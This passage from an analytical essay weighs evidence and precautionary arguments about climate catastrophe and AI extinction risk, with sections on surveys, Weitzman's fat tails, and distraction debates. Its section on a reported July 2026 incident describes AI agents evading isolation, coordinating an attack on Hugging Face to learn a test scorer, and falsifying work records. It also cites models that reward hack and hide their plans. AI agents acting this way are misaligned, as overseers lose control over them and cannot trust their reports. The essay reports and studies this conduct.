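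Burgess and colleagues also worried about the effects of apocalyptic climate talk. They pointed out that false predictions of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to programmes of forced sterilisation and abortion. Nature's editors made a similar complaint about AI doomsday stories.

In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) conceded that the highest emissions pathways look unlikely. They argued that the world could still reach the same temperatures if the Earth responds more strongly than expected or if emissions continue for longer. They also said that Burgess and colleagues had confused high warming with catastrophe, since a fragile society might break down at a lower temperature. The distinction is sound, but it leaves open how fragile modern societies are.

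Kemp and colleagues divide the risk into five layers: emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies and the way people react. They suppose that each layer has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe and that the layers are independent, which makes the chance of a catastrophe somewhere 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. The arithmetic is correct, but it is poor evidence for a 5% risk. The 99% is only an assumption, and the result depends on treating each layer as able to cause a catastrophe by itself. High emissions harm nobody unless the Earth warms and the warming does damage. If a catastrophe instead required a one-in-a-hundred failure at all five layers, the chance would be one in ten billion. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, partly because trouble at one layer makes trouble at the next more likely.

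Later work has not settled the question. Peñuelas and Nogué (2023), in *Catastrophic climate change and the collapse of human societies*, supported more attention to collapse and pointed to the fires, droughts, hunger and unrest of recent years. A philosophical paper from the same year, *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, defines societal collapse as a steep decline in a society's capacity to provide goods such as food, housing and security. It treats collapse caused by warming as a "non-negligible possibility", which is about as vague as the "extremely unlikely" that Richards and colleagues applied to AI. But a 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, notes that the IPCC's narrower range for climate sensitivity suggested lower odds of the most extreme outcomes, although thawing permafrost and other feedbacks leave a lot of uncertainty.

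### What supports the argument from goals and power?

The case for AI extinction risk is mainly a theoretical argument, though some recent experiments address its early steps. A system would have to end up with a badly specified goal, resist correction and be capable enough to prevail. Because all three steps have to hold, extinction could be improbable even if each step is fairly plausible.

Yoshua Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research assessment published in February 2026. It cites models that can tell a test from real use, and models that "reward hack", which means scoring well on a task without doing it as intended, and learn to hide their plans for doing so. Bengio signed the CAIS statement, but the report's conclusions are restrained. It concludes that current systems do not pose immediate risks of loss of control, and that there is too little evidence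 to determine reliably whether today's abilities and tendencies would grow into such a risk. Researchers also lack detailed accounts of how the threat would unfold.

Other researchers are trying to make the risk easier to measure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends tracking abilities a system would need to escape control, such as copying itself or resisting shutdown, and separately studying how often and why systems use these abilities. Like the search for early signs of climate tipping points, this is difficult because nobody knows where the threshold is.

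Only argument supports the last step in the case for AI extinction, from loss of control to everyone's death. Bengio and his co-authors define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts their definition and notes that even irreversible cases would vary in severity and would not always lead to extinction or catastrophe.

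Some people try to make up for the missing evidence by surveying experts. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes that bad.

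The survey deserves less trust than its size suggests. Only about 15% of the people contacted replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. The question combined extinction with disempowerment. When the researchers asked a different group about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by human inability to control AI, the median rose to 10%, although the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. The forecasts of AI progress were also inconsistent. Respondents gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but at every occupation only by 2116, although the two questions are nearly equivalent.

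In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that compared AI specialists with "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The specialists' median estimate of the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to bring their estimates closer. Neither group has a record of forecasting events so far ahead. Kemp and colleagues wrote in defence of their climate work that even superforecasters can't accurately predict geopolitical events more than a year ahead, which is equally a reason to doubt precise odds of extinction by AI, whether high or low.

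Swoboda and colleagues conclude that at least one set of leading experts is fundamentally wrong, because Hinton takes the danger seriously and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, dismisses it. Climate scientists have no such split about the cause of warming. The agreement in their papers also reflects conclusions drawn from data, whereas the 5% figure is the middle of a wide range of guesses. The surveys do show that many people who build AI take extinction seriously, which makes "fantasy" hard to defend, but the surveys can't establish how likely extinction is.

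### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

During a test of hacking skill in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the company where Luccioni had been climate lead. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days to investigate.

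OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Some agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks, looked for ways to cheat, and found that they could exchange messages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents recognised that the attack fell outside their assignment and joined it anyway. They seem to have joined mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the rest. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own work, and the investigators found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the records they evaluated.

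Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, called the attack a turning point. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last one people get.

The attack is much better evidence than a thought experiment. The agents pursued an aim that their developers did not intend, got around a barrier and tried to hide what they had done. Secrecy and company were both useful for getting a passing score, so the agents didn't need to value either for its own sake. This is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. A commenter under Cotra's post made the same point without mentioning malice, saying that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator can all become useful to a system trying very hard to complete a task.

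But the agents were trying to pass a test, which is very far from killing eight billion people, and they depended throughout on computers that people were running. The attack wound down after many of their runs ended on 12 July. The incident also doesn't show what the same systems would do with more at stake. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether an agent would have been willing to do something worse in other circumstances.

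The investigation also had limits. METR had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable", and its data missed a small part of the activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, though METR says the text lost nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators affected some decisions about editing and redaction. These pressures would more likely soften the account than exaggerate it.

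Five months before the attack, Bengio and his co-authors had written that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. The attack doesn't refute them under their strict definition of the term, since it was over within days. But it does give good reason not to assume that AI agents will stay isolated. As evidence for extinction, the attack is comparable to a deadly heatwave as evidence for climate catastrophe. It confirms an early part of the mechanism and leaves the last part as uncertain as before.

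### "No empirical warrant"

The most systematic sceptical paper, *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), appeared some months before the attack. It examined *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. El Louadi argued that both depend on a chain from runaway self-improvement to superintelligence to lethal misalignment, and that nobody had observed any of the three. He concluded that the claims lacked empirical support and distracted people from the power of a few large companies.

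He is right to reject certainty. Yudkowsky and Soares present extinction as the inevitable result of building superhuman AI, but no evidence from before or after his paper supports that much confidence.

El Louadi's claim about self-improvement has held up less well, though its strictest form still stands. He found "exactly zero instances" of sustained, autonomous self-improvement in the sixty years since I. J. Good described it. Experiments produced modest gains over a cycle or two and then levelled off, and people supplied every major new design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes progress in abilities related to automating AI research, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites work on systems that improve the software around them. Neither development amounts to a machine that redesigns itself without people. But sixty years without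 an example are weaker evidence than they sound, because for most of that time no machine could write a useful program.

He also argues that progress is slowing. Between 2020 and 2025, yearly research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as models approached that limit, however fast their abilities were improving. His other graph shows smooth improvement with no sudden jump. This is evidence against an explosion having begun by 2025, but smooth improvement can still reach a dangerous level.

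The events of July 2026 most damaged the claim that nobody had observed autonomous strategic awareness. People can argue about whether the phrase fits agents that divided up work, reasoned about their examiner and tried to falsify their records, but it is no longer reasonable to say that nothing of the kind has happened. El Louadi also cited chatbots' tendency to flatter their users as evidence against instrumental convergence, since flattery looks like deference. But flattery could equally be an example of the first step in the argument for extinction risk, in which a system learns to win approval when people wanted it to be truthful.

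He also treats evidence unevenly. He sorts risks into "observable" and "speculative" ones, but lists more than 300 million jobs "at risk" as observable, though that figure is a forecast. Nobody has observed job losses on that scale or a superintelligence.

### Would people have time to stop it?

Richards and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence exists and ask how it would kill everyone. They say that when one species has wiped out another, it has done so by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, or by changing the environment, and that intelligence did not decide the outcome. For example, the spread of plants in the Late Devonian probably helped to cause a mass extinction that removed three-quarters of all species, many of them presumably more intelligent than plants.

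They argue that current AI can't do any of these things by itself. People supply its electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligent system would presumably see that it needs them. It could do without people only if somebody first automated mining, shipping, power generation and chip-making, and robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. It could kill large numbers of people with weapons of mass destruction only if it controlled those weapons. Its effect on the climate depends on data centres that people choose to build. Each of these conditions is a "checkpoint" at which people could notice the danger and step in.

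The point about dependence is the strongest in the essay. It concerns physical things, anyone can check how much AI still depends on people, and it is a good reply to those who jump from "smarter than us" to "everyone dies". But a system that needed human workers would have a reason to keep some people alive, and no reason to let them overrule it, so the argument is a better reason to doubt extinction than to doubt a permanent loss of control. Past extinctions are also a doubtful guide, because no species in the fossil record could design a pathogen.

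Some versions of the argument are shorter. Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was not to build one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023, according to Swoboda and colleagues, he was warning of existential risk from AI, though his concern was mostly misuse.

Swoboda and colleagues distinguish checkpoints before superintelligence from those after it, and have little faith in the later ones. A superintelligent system could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into military networks and keep copies of itself in many places, so attempts to switch it off might well fail. They find the earlier checkpoint, the decision whether to build such a system, more promising. But people would have to recognise the danger in time and agree to hold back, and new abilities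 have repeatedly surprised developers. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023, though OpenAI did pause some training after the Hugging Face attack.

Their reply on the later checkpoints is weaker than it looks. They define superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain, and then credit it with whatever it would need to win. But a very persuasive system still might not persuade everybody, and no amount of intelligence can build a chip factory overnight. Both sides are speculating about how far planning ability can make up for having no hands, because nobody has evidence about it.

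There is now a little evidence about the earlier checkpoints. Isolation was supposed to contain OpenAI's agents, but they got around it without anyone deciding to let them. People might also pass a checkpoint on purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that control could be lost through deliberate decisions to release highly autonomous systems. The physical checkpoints are still in place, and the July attack did not test them. But Richards and colleagues also describe checkpoints as red flags that would show when a hypothetical risk was becoming pressing. By that standard, the attack was a small red flag, which people who rely on checkpoints have particular reason to take seriously.

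### Extinction compared with extinction

The evidence that climate change could cause a catastrophe short of extinction is stronger than the evidence that AI could, but the gap is smaller than it is for present harm. Researchers have measured how heat affects crops and bodies, and they can estimate the chance of 3 or 4 °C of warming. They can't say with any confidence whether societies would collapse at those temperatures. The observations of AI are fewer and more recent, and they concern systems much weaker than the ones people fear.

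The evidence for climate catastrophe is stronger only for outcomes short of extinction. Nobody has shown how either warming or AI would kill every human being. Kemp and colleagues say the closest attempts to study whether warming could do so have come in popular science books, including one in which Lynas concludes that 6 °C of warming "imperils even the survival of humans as a species".

The two gaps are different, however. Scientists understand warming well enough to identify obstacles to extinction. Some regions would stay cool enough to live in, the largest rises in sea level would take a very long time, and most countries will probably be richer. Much of the good evidence about climate change is therefore evidence that it will not kill everyone. The AI systems in question don't exist yet, and the closest thing to similar reassurance about them is the set of physical limits that Richards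 and colleagues describe.

So weaker evidence doesn't mean that the risk is smaller. A doctor who has run every test can be confident that an illness isn't fatal. She has less evidence that a patient she has never examined is in danger, but she also has less reason to reassure him, and no grounds for telling him that he is dying. The critics can fairly call the survey figure of 5% a guess, but any figure for human extinction through warming is also a guess, including 80,000 Hours' very low one.

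## If a small chance of disaster justifies climate action, does it also justify concern about AI?

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that warming or AI will cause human extinction, but people still have to decide what to do about both. Supporters of climate action have long argued that governments should not wait for certainty. In the Bergen Declaration of 1990, ministers at the UN Economic Commission for Europe agreed that where damage could be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone measures against it. The philosopher Rupert Read quotes the declaration in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*. If this argument is sound for warming, its supporters need a reason not to apply it to AI.

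### Why uncertainty can strengthen the case for action

Uncertainty raises the expected damage from warming even if catastrophe is ignored. Wagner and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Confronting Deep and Persistent Climate Uncertainty*, compare 3 °C of warming for certain with an even chance of 2 °C or 4 °C. The average is the same, but the gamble is worse because each extra degree does more damage than the one before. If damage rises with the square of the warming, the gamble is as bad as about 3.2 °C for certain. Read concludes that if climate models are as unreliable as sceptics claim, that is a reason to do more about warming, not less, because it could turn out much worse than the models suggest.

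The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman took this reasoning much further. Most economists compared the cost of cutting emissions with the damage from moderate warming, and left out extreme outcomes or cut them off at an arbitrary point. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman argued that these extreme outcomes could outweigh everything else in the calculation.

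He started from how little anyone knows about them. In *Some Basic Economics of Extreme Climate Change*, a less technical paper from the same year, he pointed out that carbon dioxide had stayed between 180 and 300 parts per million for 800,000 years and had now reached 385. It had risen by 30 parts per million in 17 years, and had never before risen by more than that in a thousand years. Since nobody has seen the planet respond to such a change, researchers have to guess how wide the range of outcomes is. Anyone who admits this must allow for the chance that the range is much wider than it looks, and so must assign a higher probability to extreme warming.

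Statisticians say that such a range has a fat tail, because the probability of ever larger outcomes falls only slowly. Height has a thin tail, and nobody is twice as tall as the average adult. Wealth has a fat one, and plenty of people are a hundred times as rich as average. In a simplified version of Weitzman's argument, a disaster of size s adds to the expected cost in proportion to

eˢ ÷ sᵐ

where e is about 2.718. The lower part is the fat tail. The chance of a disaster shrinks as a power of its size, and it shrinks faster if m is large, which means that people know a lot from observation or theory. The upper part is how badly people would need a little extra wealth in such a disaster, and it grows exponentially as they approach ruin.

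Suppose, for illustration, that m is 10. A disaster of size 1 then adds 2.7 to the sum, one of size 10 adds about two millionths, one of size 40 adds about 22, and one of size 50 adds more than 50,000. The tiny contribution at size 10 is therefore no reason to ignore larger disasters. Better knowledge changes the size at which the contributions start to rise, but it doesn't prevent them from rising eventually.

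Weitzman called his result the dismal theorem. Taken literally, it means that people should pay almost anything to reduce the risk, but he did not believe they should. His practical point was that the answer depends on where an economist cuts off the tail, and nobody has a good reason for choosing one cutoff over another.

He estimated that if governments tightened policy only gradually, there was about a 5% chance of more than 10 °C of warming over roughly two centuries, and about a 1% chance of more than 20 °C. He called these estimates "wildly uncertain" and "unbelievably crude", and based them on the climate research of 2007. Newer work makes such extremes look less likely. According to Dethier's *Methodologies of Uncertainty*, the IPCC's 2021 report gives 5 °C as the top of its "very likely" range for climate sensitivity, though the IPCC is less confident in that limit than in the lower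 one.

The argument doesn't depend on the figures. Weitzman complained that economists dismissed extreme warming as too speculative to take seriously. He argued that, other things being equal, "the more speculative and fuzzy" the tiny probabilities of extreme events are, the less anyone can ignore them. Someone who accepts this about warming can't dismiss AI extinction merely by calling it speculative.

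Weitzman compared climate policy with insurance. A homeowner pays for fire insurance every year, even though she doesn't expect a fire, because losing the house would ruin her. On this view, the main question about emissions is how much insurance to buy. Weitzman admitted he didn't know, but as a crude yardstick he suggested the roughly 3% of national income that the United States already spent on a clean environment.

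The comparison with insurance helps only up to a point. Insurers set their prices from records of past fires, but there are no records of a global civilisation collapsing. Insurance also compensates people after a loss, which would be impossible after extinction. Cutting emissions is more like installing sprinklers, because both reduce the damage.

### Is climate change special?

Weitzman saw that his argument might apply to other dangers. Fourteen years before the CAIS statement, he listed about half a dozen "nightmare scenarios" that might be as bad as catastrophic warming, including pandemics, asteroids, biotechnology, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems". He thought each might deserve its own analysis, but felt that none was nearly as critical as climate change. He wrote that this was perhaps "little more than raw intuition" and supported it with two comparisons.

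Weitzman compared climate change with genetically modified crops and asteroids. People fear that engineered genes will escape and devastate wild species, but countless mutations have already occurred over millions of years, and the species that survived are hard to displace. Astronomers know enough about orbits and past collisions to say with some confidence that a huge asteroid impact is very improbable. Weitzman estimated that a climate cataclysm was roughly 10,000 times as likely over two centuries as an impact of the kind that comes once in a hundred million years, though his own numbers give 5,000. Existing knowledge limits how much there is to fear from modified crops and asteroids, but warming this fast has no precedent, so people know much less about where it will stop.

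Weitzman gave no reason for ranking runaway computers below warming, and neither comparison provides one, because evolution has not tested advanced AI systems against the rest of nature and there is no record of past takeovers to count. If warming is special because we don't know the limits of the damage, we don't know them for AI either. But for climate, Weitzman could combine 22 published studies of climate sensitivity into a crude probability. He thought that no other catastrophe had a "smoking gun" quite like it, and there is still nothing comparable for AI.

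Weitzman's main opponent was the economist William Nordhaus, who left civilisation-ending warming out of his calculations. Dethier, a philosopher, argues that the two hardly disagreed about the evidence. Both thought that such an outcome was very unlikely and that nobody could say how unlikely. Weitzman wanted to count it anyway, while Nordhaus wanted to work with the best current estimates and revise policy as surprises arrived.

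Dethier regards this as a choice of method that evidence alone can't settle. An economist can defend using either method, but not switching between them. Counting climate disasters of unknown probability while ignoring other such disasters will make some policies look better than they would under either method. Weitzman's method would also have to count dangers such as Dethier's example of a "Skynet-style AI", named after the machine in the Terminator films. Dethier says that because this danger is far more speculative than a climate catastrophe, the tail of its probability distribution might need to be much thicker.

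Weitzman's method gives a danger more weight the less is known about it. That may be a better reason to distrust the method than to fear AI, but it is still hard to justify applying the method to warming and not to AI.

Counting both dangers also changes the value of protecting against either. Eliminating a 1% chance of climate catastrophe over the next 200 years is worth much less if something else will probably destroy civilisation first. But Dethier cites evidence that people become more cautious about one risk when they face others, and he considers the conflict unresolved.

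### Big bang, low bar

Price applies similar reasoning to AI directly. His slogan, "big bang, low bar", means that a worse danger deserves attention at a lower probability.

He takes part of the argument from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who holds that people are responsible for considering what happens if they are wrong. An emergency room admits many patients with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending home someone who is having a heart attack could kill them. A criminal court lets some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is worse. Doctors and judges may make mistakes equally often, but doctors should err toward admitting patients and judges toward acquitting defendants.

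Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. Seven people died. NASA's managers aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. With AI, the possible loss is eight billion people, so Price turns to the stricter standard of commercial aviation. About 100,000 flights take off each day and about three serious accidents happen each year, or roughly one in 10 million flights. He proposes this as "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity.

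Price's standard is crude because the aviation figure is a risk per flight, and it is unclear what counts as a flight for AI. It could be a new model, a year or a century, and the standard would be far stricter for a century than for a single model. Still, almost any serious estimate of extinction risk would exceed the aviation figure. 80,000 Hours guesses that warming's indirect contribution to existential risk is about one in 1,000, which is very low but still ten thousand times higher. Anyone who adopts Price's standard therefore has to take both warming and AI seriously.

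Price uses the principle against the editors of Nature, who had asked people to stop talking about AI doomsday. He takes no position on how likely doomsday is, but argues that the editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss the warnings of leading scientists with the certainty that such high stakes demand. He calls their dismissiveness "little short of reckless", and the most charitable explanation he offers is that they missed the principle.

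The charge is fair against critics who dismiss the danger. It is weaker against the editors' complaint about priorities, because a risk can deserve attention without being a top priority. Price's use of Douglas also overlooks that which mistake is worse depends on the proposed response. He puts the burden of proof on people who want to set the danger aside, as in the emergency room. But if the response is to ban a technology, a false alarm would deprive many people of their work, their freedom to do research and whatever good the technology would have done. In that case the courtroom is at least as good a model.

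### A worked example

Suppose that a disaster has probability p and would cause a loss L, and that a policy costing C would remove a share r of the risk. The policy pays when

p × r × L > C

Suppose a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 and a policy to reduce its risk would cost 1. If the risk is 1%, the expected loss is 10, and the policy is worthwhile if it removes more than 10% of the risk. If the risk is 0.1%, the expected loss is only 1, so even a policy that eliminated the risk would just break even, and the risk cannot justify the cost. At that same risk, a small research programme costing 0.01 would be worthwhile if it removed more than 1% of the risk.

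| Probability of disaster | Expected loss | Share of risk a policy costing 1 must remove | Share of risk research costing 0.01 must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | More than 10% | More than 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1 | More than 100%, so it never pays | More than 1% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | Never pays | More than 10% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.0001 | Never pays | Never pays |

A study can be worth paying for even if it removes no risk itself, because it can change a later decision. Suppose the 0.1% reflects a one-in-ten chance that the danger is real and has a probability of 1%, and a nine-in-ten chance that there is no danger. A policy that costs 1 and removes half the risk would save only 0.5 on average, so it isn't worth adopting yet. If a study could find out whether the danger is real, people could adopt the policy only if it is. The policy would then save 5 and cost 1, a gain of 4. A one-in-ten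 chance of gaining 4 is worth 0.4, so people should pay up to 0.4 for the study. Real studies are rarely so conclusive and would be worth less.

The bottom row of the table depends heavily on setting L at 1,000. If we value each of eight billion lives at a million dollars and ignore future generations, removing a one in 10 million risk of extinction is worth $800 million. That would pay for a lot of research, but it is far less than the cost of stopping AI development. So Price's threshold can be right for deciding which risks deserve attention and still be far too low to justify drastic action.

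Weitzman drew the same distinction for climate. In the less technical paper, he argued for serious research into emergency geoengineering, meaning ways to cool the planet quickly, such as putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. He wanted to find out whether it would work and what harm it would do, not to have governments rely on it instead of cutting emissions.

### Can anyone put a number on the risk?

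Arvind Narayanan, one of Lazar's co-authors in answering the CAIS statement, and his fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that forecasters have no acceptable way to justify a value for p, the probability of extinction by AI. Car insurers can count past accidents, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to a large one because the physics is the same, but nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

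Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record can't show whether she exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. She would exaggerate a one in a million risk ten-thousandfold, yet under a common scoring method it would take about 100 million forecasts to show that the other forecaster was better. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to work on it. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the higher estimates from AI experts were at least a hundred times the lower ones from superforecasters.

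Their conclusion is political as well as statistical. They hold that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants restrictions must justify the probability estimate used to support them.

Price answers this kind of objection by saying that the difference from Challenger is one of degree, since the engineers had no large statistical trials either and people who have to choose must work with rough judgements. That is true, but the engineers did have data on how the seals behaved, and a hundredfold difference in p is enough to reverse almost any answer in the worked example. Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument about costly policies. Their argument is much weaker against cheap ones, because research that costs very little is worth funding across a wide range of probabilities. They accept this,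 and recommend policies that would be helpful "even if the risk is negligible".

They go too far when they add that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. A commenter asked how they could know this if the risk is so hard to estimate. The commenter also suggested that policies should help if the risk turns out to be high, which seems right.

The objection also weakens arguments based on worst-case climate scenarios. Scientists can justify a probability for 4 °C of warming, but not for the collapse or extinction that might follow, because, as with AI, they have no record of similar cases and no tested theory. Anybody who rejects probability estimates for AI extinction on these grounds should also reject them for climate extinction. Climate campaigners would lose little, since heat deaths and ruined harvests are reason enough to cut emissions, but people who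 want to restrict AI for fear of extinction have fewer other reasons to give.

### Does the argument prove too much?

In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises you an enormous reward tomorrow. However unlikely you think he is to keep his promise, he can name a reward so large that multiplying it by the probability seems to require you to hand the wallet over. The name comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment makes it rational to believe in God. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same logic when people treat extinction as an unfathomably large loss because it would prevent all future lives, which makes avoiding it everyone's top priority, whatever its probability.

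Price concedes that this is a reasonable point, but says it isn't relevant to AI because the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny". This answer relies on expert estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject, so it will satisfy only people who already trust those estimates.

Weitzman's argument is at least as vulnerable to the charge of Pascal's mugging. In one of his examples, he values the survival of civilisation at 1,000 times consumption and sets the probability of a life-ending catastrophe at 0.5%, which implies that people should be willing to give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid it. No government would propose this, and Weitzman never did. A critic who ignores AI extinction because of Pascal's mugging has the same reason to ignore the most extreme climate scenarios.

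One can resist the mugger without ignoring climate or AI risk. Read reserves precaution for cases where science indicates "a real (not merely a 'logical') possibility" of very great harm. The mugger's promise fails that test because no observation makes it more credible than its opposite. Runaway warming passes because scientists know that thawing ground releases greenhouse gas. Since the Hugging Face attack, loss of control over AI passes too, at least enough to justify studying it.

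Read's test excludes silly threats but doesn't determine how much to spend on serious ones. To decide that, someone still has to estimate p, r and L, or choose measures that are worth having across most of their plausible values.

### Do the remedies work?

Nordhaus gave the best reason for treating warming and AI differently, although he was arguing about climate. As Dethier reports, he observed that a fat tail matters to policy only if some policy can make it thinner. An asteroid collision might be unimaginably bad, but if nobody could prevent one, there would be no reason to spend money trying. In that case, r in the worked example would be zero.

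For climate change, people know the sign of r. Less carbon dioxide means less warming, which lowers the chance of setting off the feedbacks Weitzman feared. Nobody knows how much a given cut in emissions would reduce the chance of extinction, but there is little reason to think the cut would increase it.

For AI, people disagree even about whether drastic action would lower the risk or raise it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures based on fear of uncontrollable superintelligence could make matters much worse. They recommend reducing uncertainty and making societies more resilient. A halt would work only if everyone stopped, since a system that nobody builds can't escape control. If careful developers stopped and reckless ones carried on, r could be negative.

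The baseline for judging an AI safety policy is also unclear. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that climate scientists can describe a world in which nobody tries to cut emissions. AI companies, however, will always put some effort into controlling their systems, because customers want products that follow instructions. So it is unclear what AI development without safety work would look like, which makes it difficult to estimate how much any extra effort achieves.

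This difference is relevant and large, but it hardly affects the case for cutting emissions. It does apply to geoengineering, whose side effects could be severe and are mostly unknown. Weitzman called for research on geoengineering before anyone needed the answer, and the same can be done for AI. Testing whether AI systems resist correction, and letting outsiders investigate when they do, costs very little compared with a halt. This work would be useful even if extinction were impossible, since nobody wants to rely on a system that falsifies its records.

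## Does talk of AI extinction distract from climate change and present harms?

Many critics think extinction warnings do harm even when the research they call for is cheap, because focusing on a hypothetical takeover takes time away from climate change or the harm AI does now. Evidence can help test this causal claim, but in 2023 people on both sides mostly asserted an answer without looking for any.

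Some critics, such as Richards and colleagues, worry mainly that talk of AI extinction draws attention away from climate change and other global dangers, while others worry that it draws attention away from AI's present harms. Nearly all the direct evidence concerns the present harms. The best evidence on climate change comes from what happened when COVID-19 took over the news.

### The argument, premise by premise

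Swoboda and colleagues turned the critics' scattered remarks into a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:

- Hype and investment in AI increase.
- Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing that companies should regulate themselves.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on AI that doesn't exist yet.

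The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts people from the real harms of today's AI. The conclusion that it does distract them follows logically, so any dispute has to be about the premises. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether extinction talk caused it and whether it would distract anyone. They find the argument "largely unsupported". The verdict suits the Future of Life Institute, where one of them works, so their reasons need checking.

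Swoboda and colleagues accept that funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023. But they think ChatGPT explains this better than talk of extinction does, because it both excited investors and alarmed other people. That explanation is convincing for 2023 but less so for earlier years. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, Sam Altman tweeted in February 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI, had helped DeepMind get early funding and had played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, the leading funder of AI safety groups, also gave OpenAI $30 million for safety work two years before the company set up its for-profit arm. Altman may have been teasing, but it is quite plausible that fear of AI helped to launch some of the companies that now build it. Still, Swoboda and colleagues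 are right that nobody has shown that this took anything away from work on present harms.

On executives, they reply that academics, politicians and campaigners also signed the CAIS statement, and that executives were prominent in policy debates long before anyone discussed AI extinction. Tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. Warnings of extinction also strengthen the case for regulation. These are good points about whether talk of extinction gave executives their prominence, but a list of signatures doesn't show who has influence with ministers.

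Their evidence about companies steering the discussion is thinner. They cite Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who in February 2024 called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's Gemini system "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. This shows that a company will talk about a present harm when its own product is in the headlines. It doesn't show what the company prefers to talk about when it has a choice. (Companies' motives for raising extinction are the subject of the next section.)

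Swoboda and colleagues point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI, from October 2023, covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. So politicians had not forgotten present harms. But legislators had already spent time debating and passing the bill Newsom vetoed, and the critics say that time is scarce. The examples are also few, all American, and from 2023 and 2024.

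The second premise assumes that the total amount of attention is fixed. Swoboda and colleagues disagree, because concern about one danger of a technology can lead people to look for others. They concede that there are some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about present harms might fund the removal of bias and abuse from training data, which some people who fear extinction would consider useless for preventing it. They therefore accept that talk of extinction may cause some distraction, but doubt that it causes much. Almost any public debate takes some attention from others, so the critics need to show that the loss is large.

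### What people think after reading about doom

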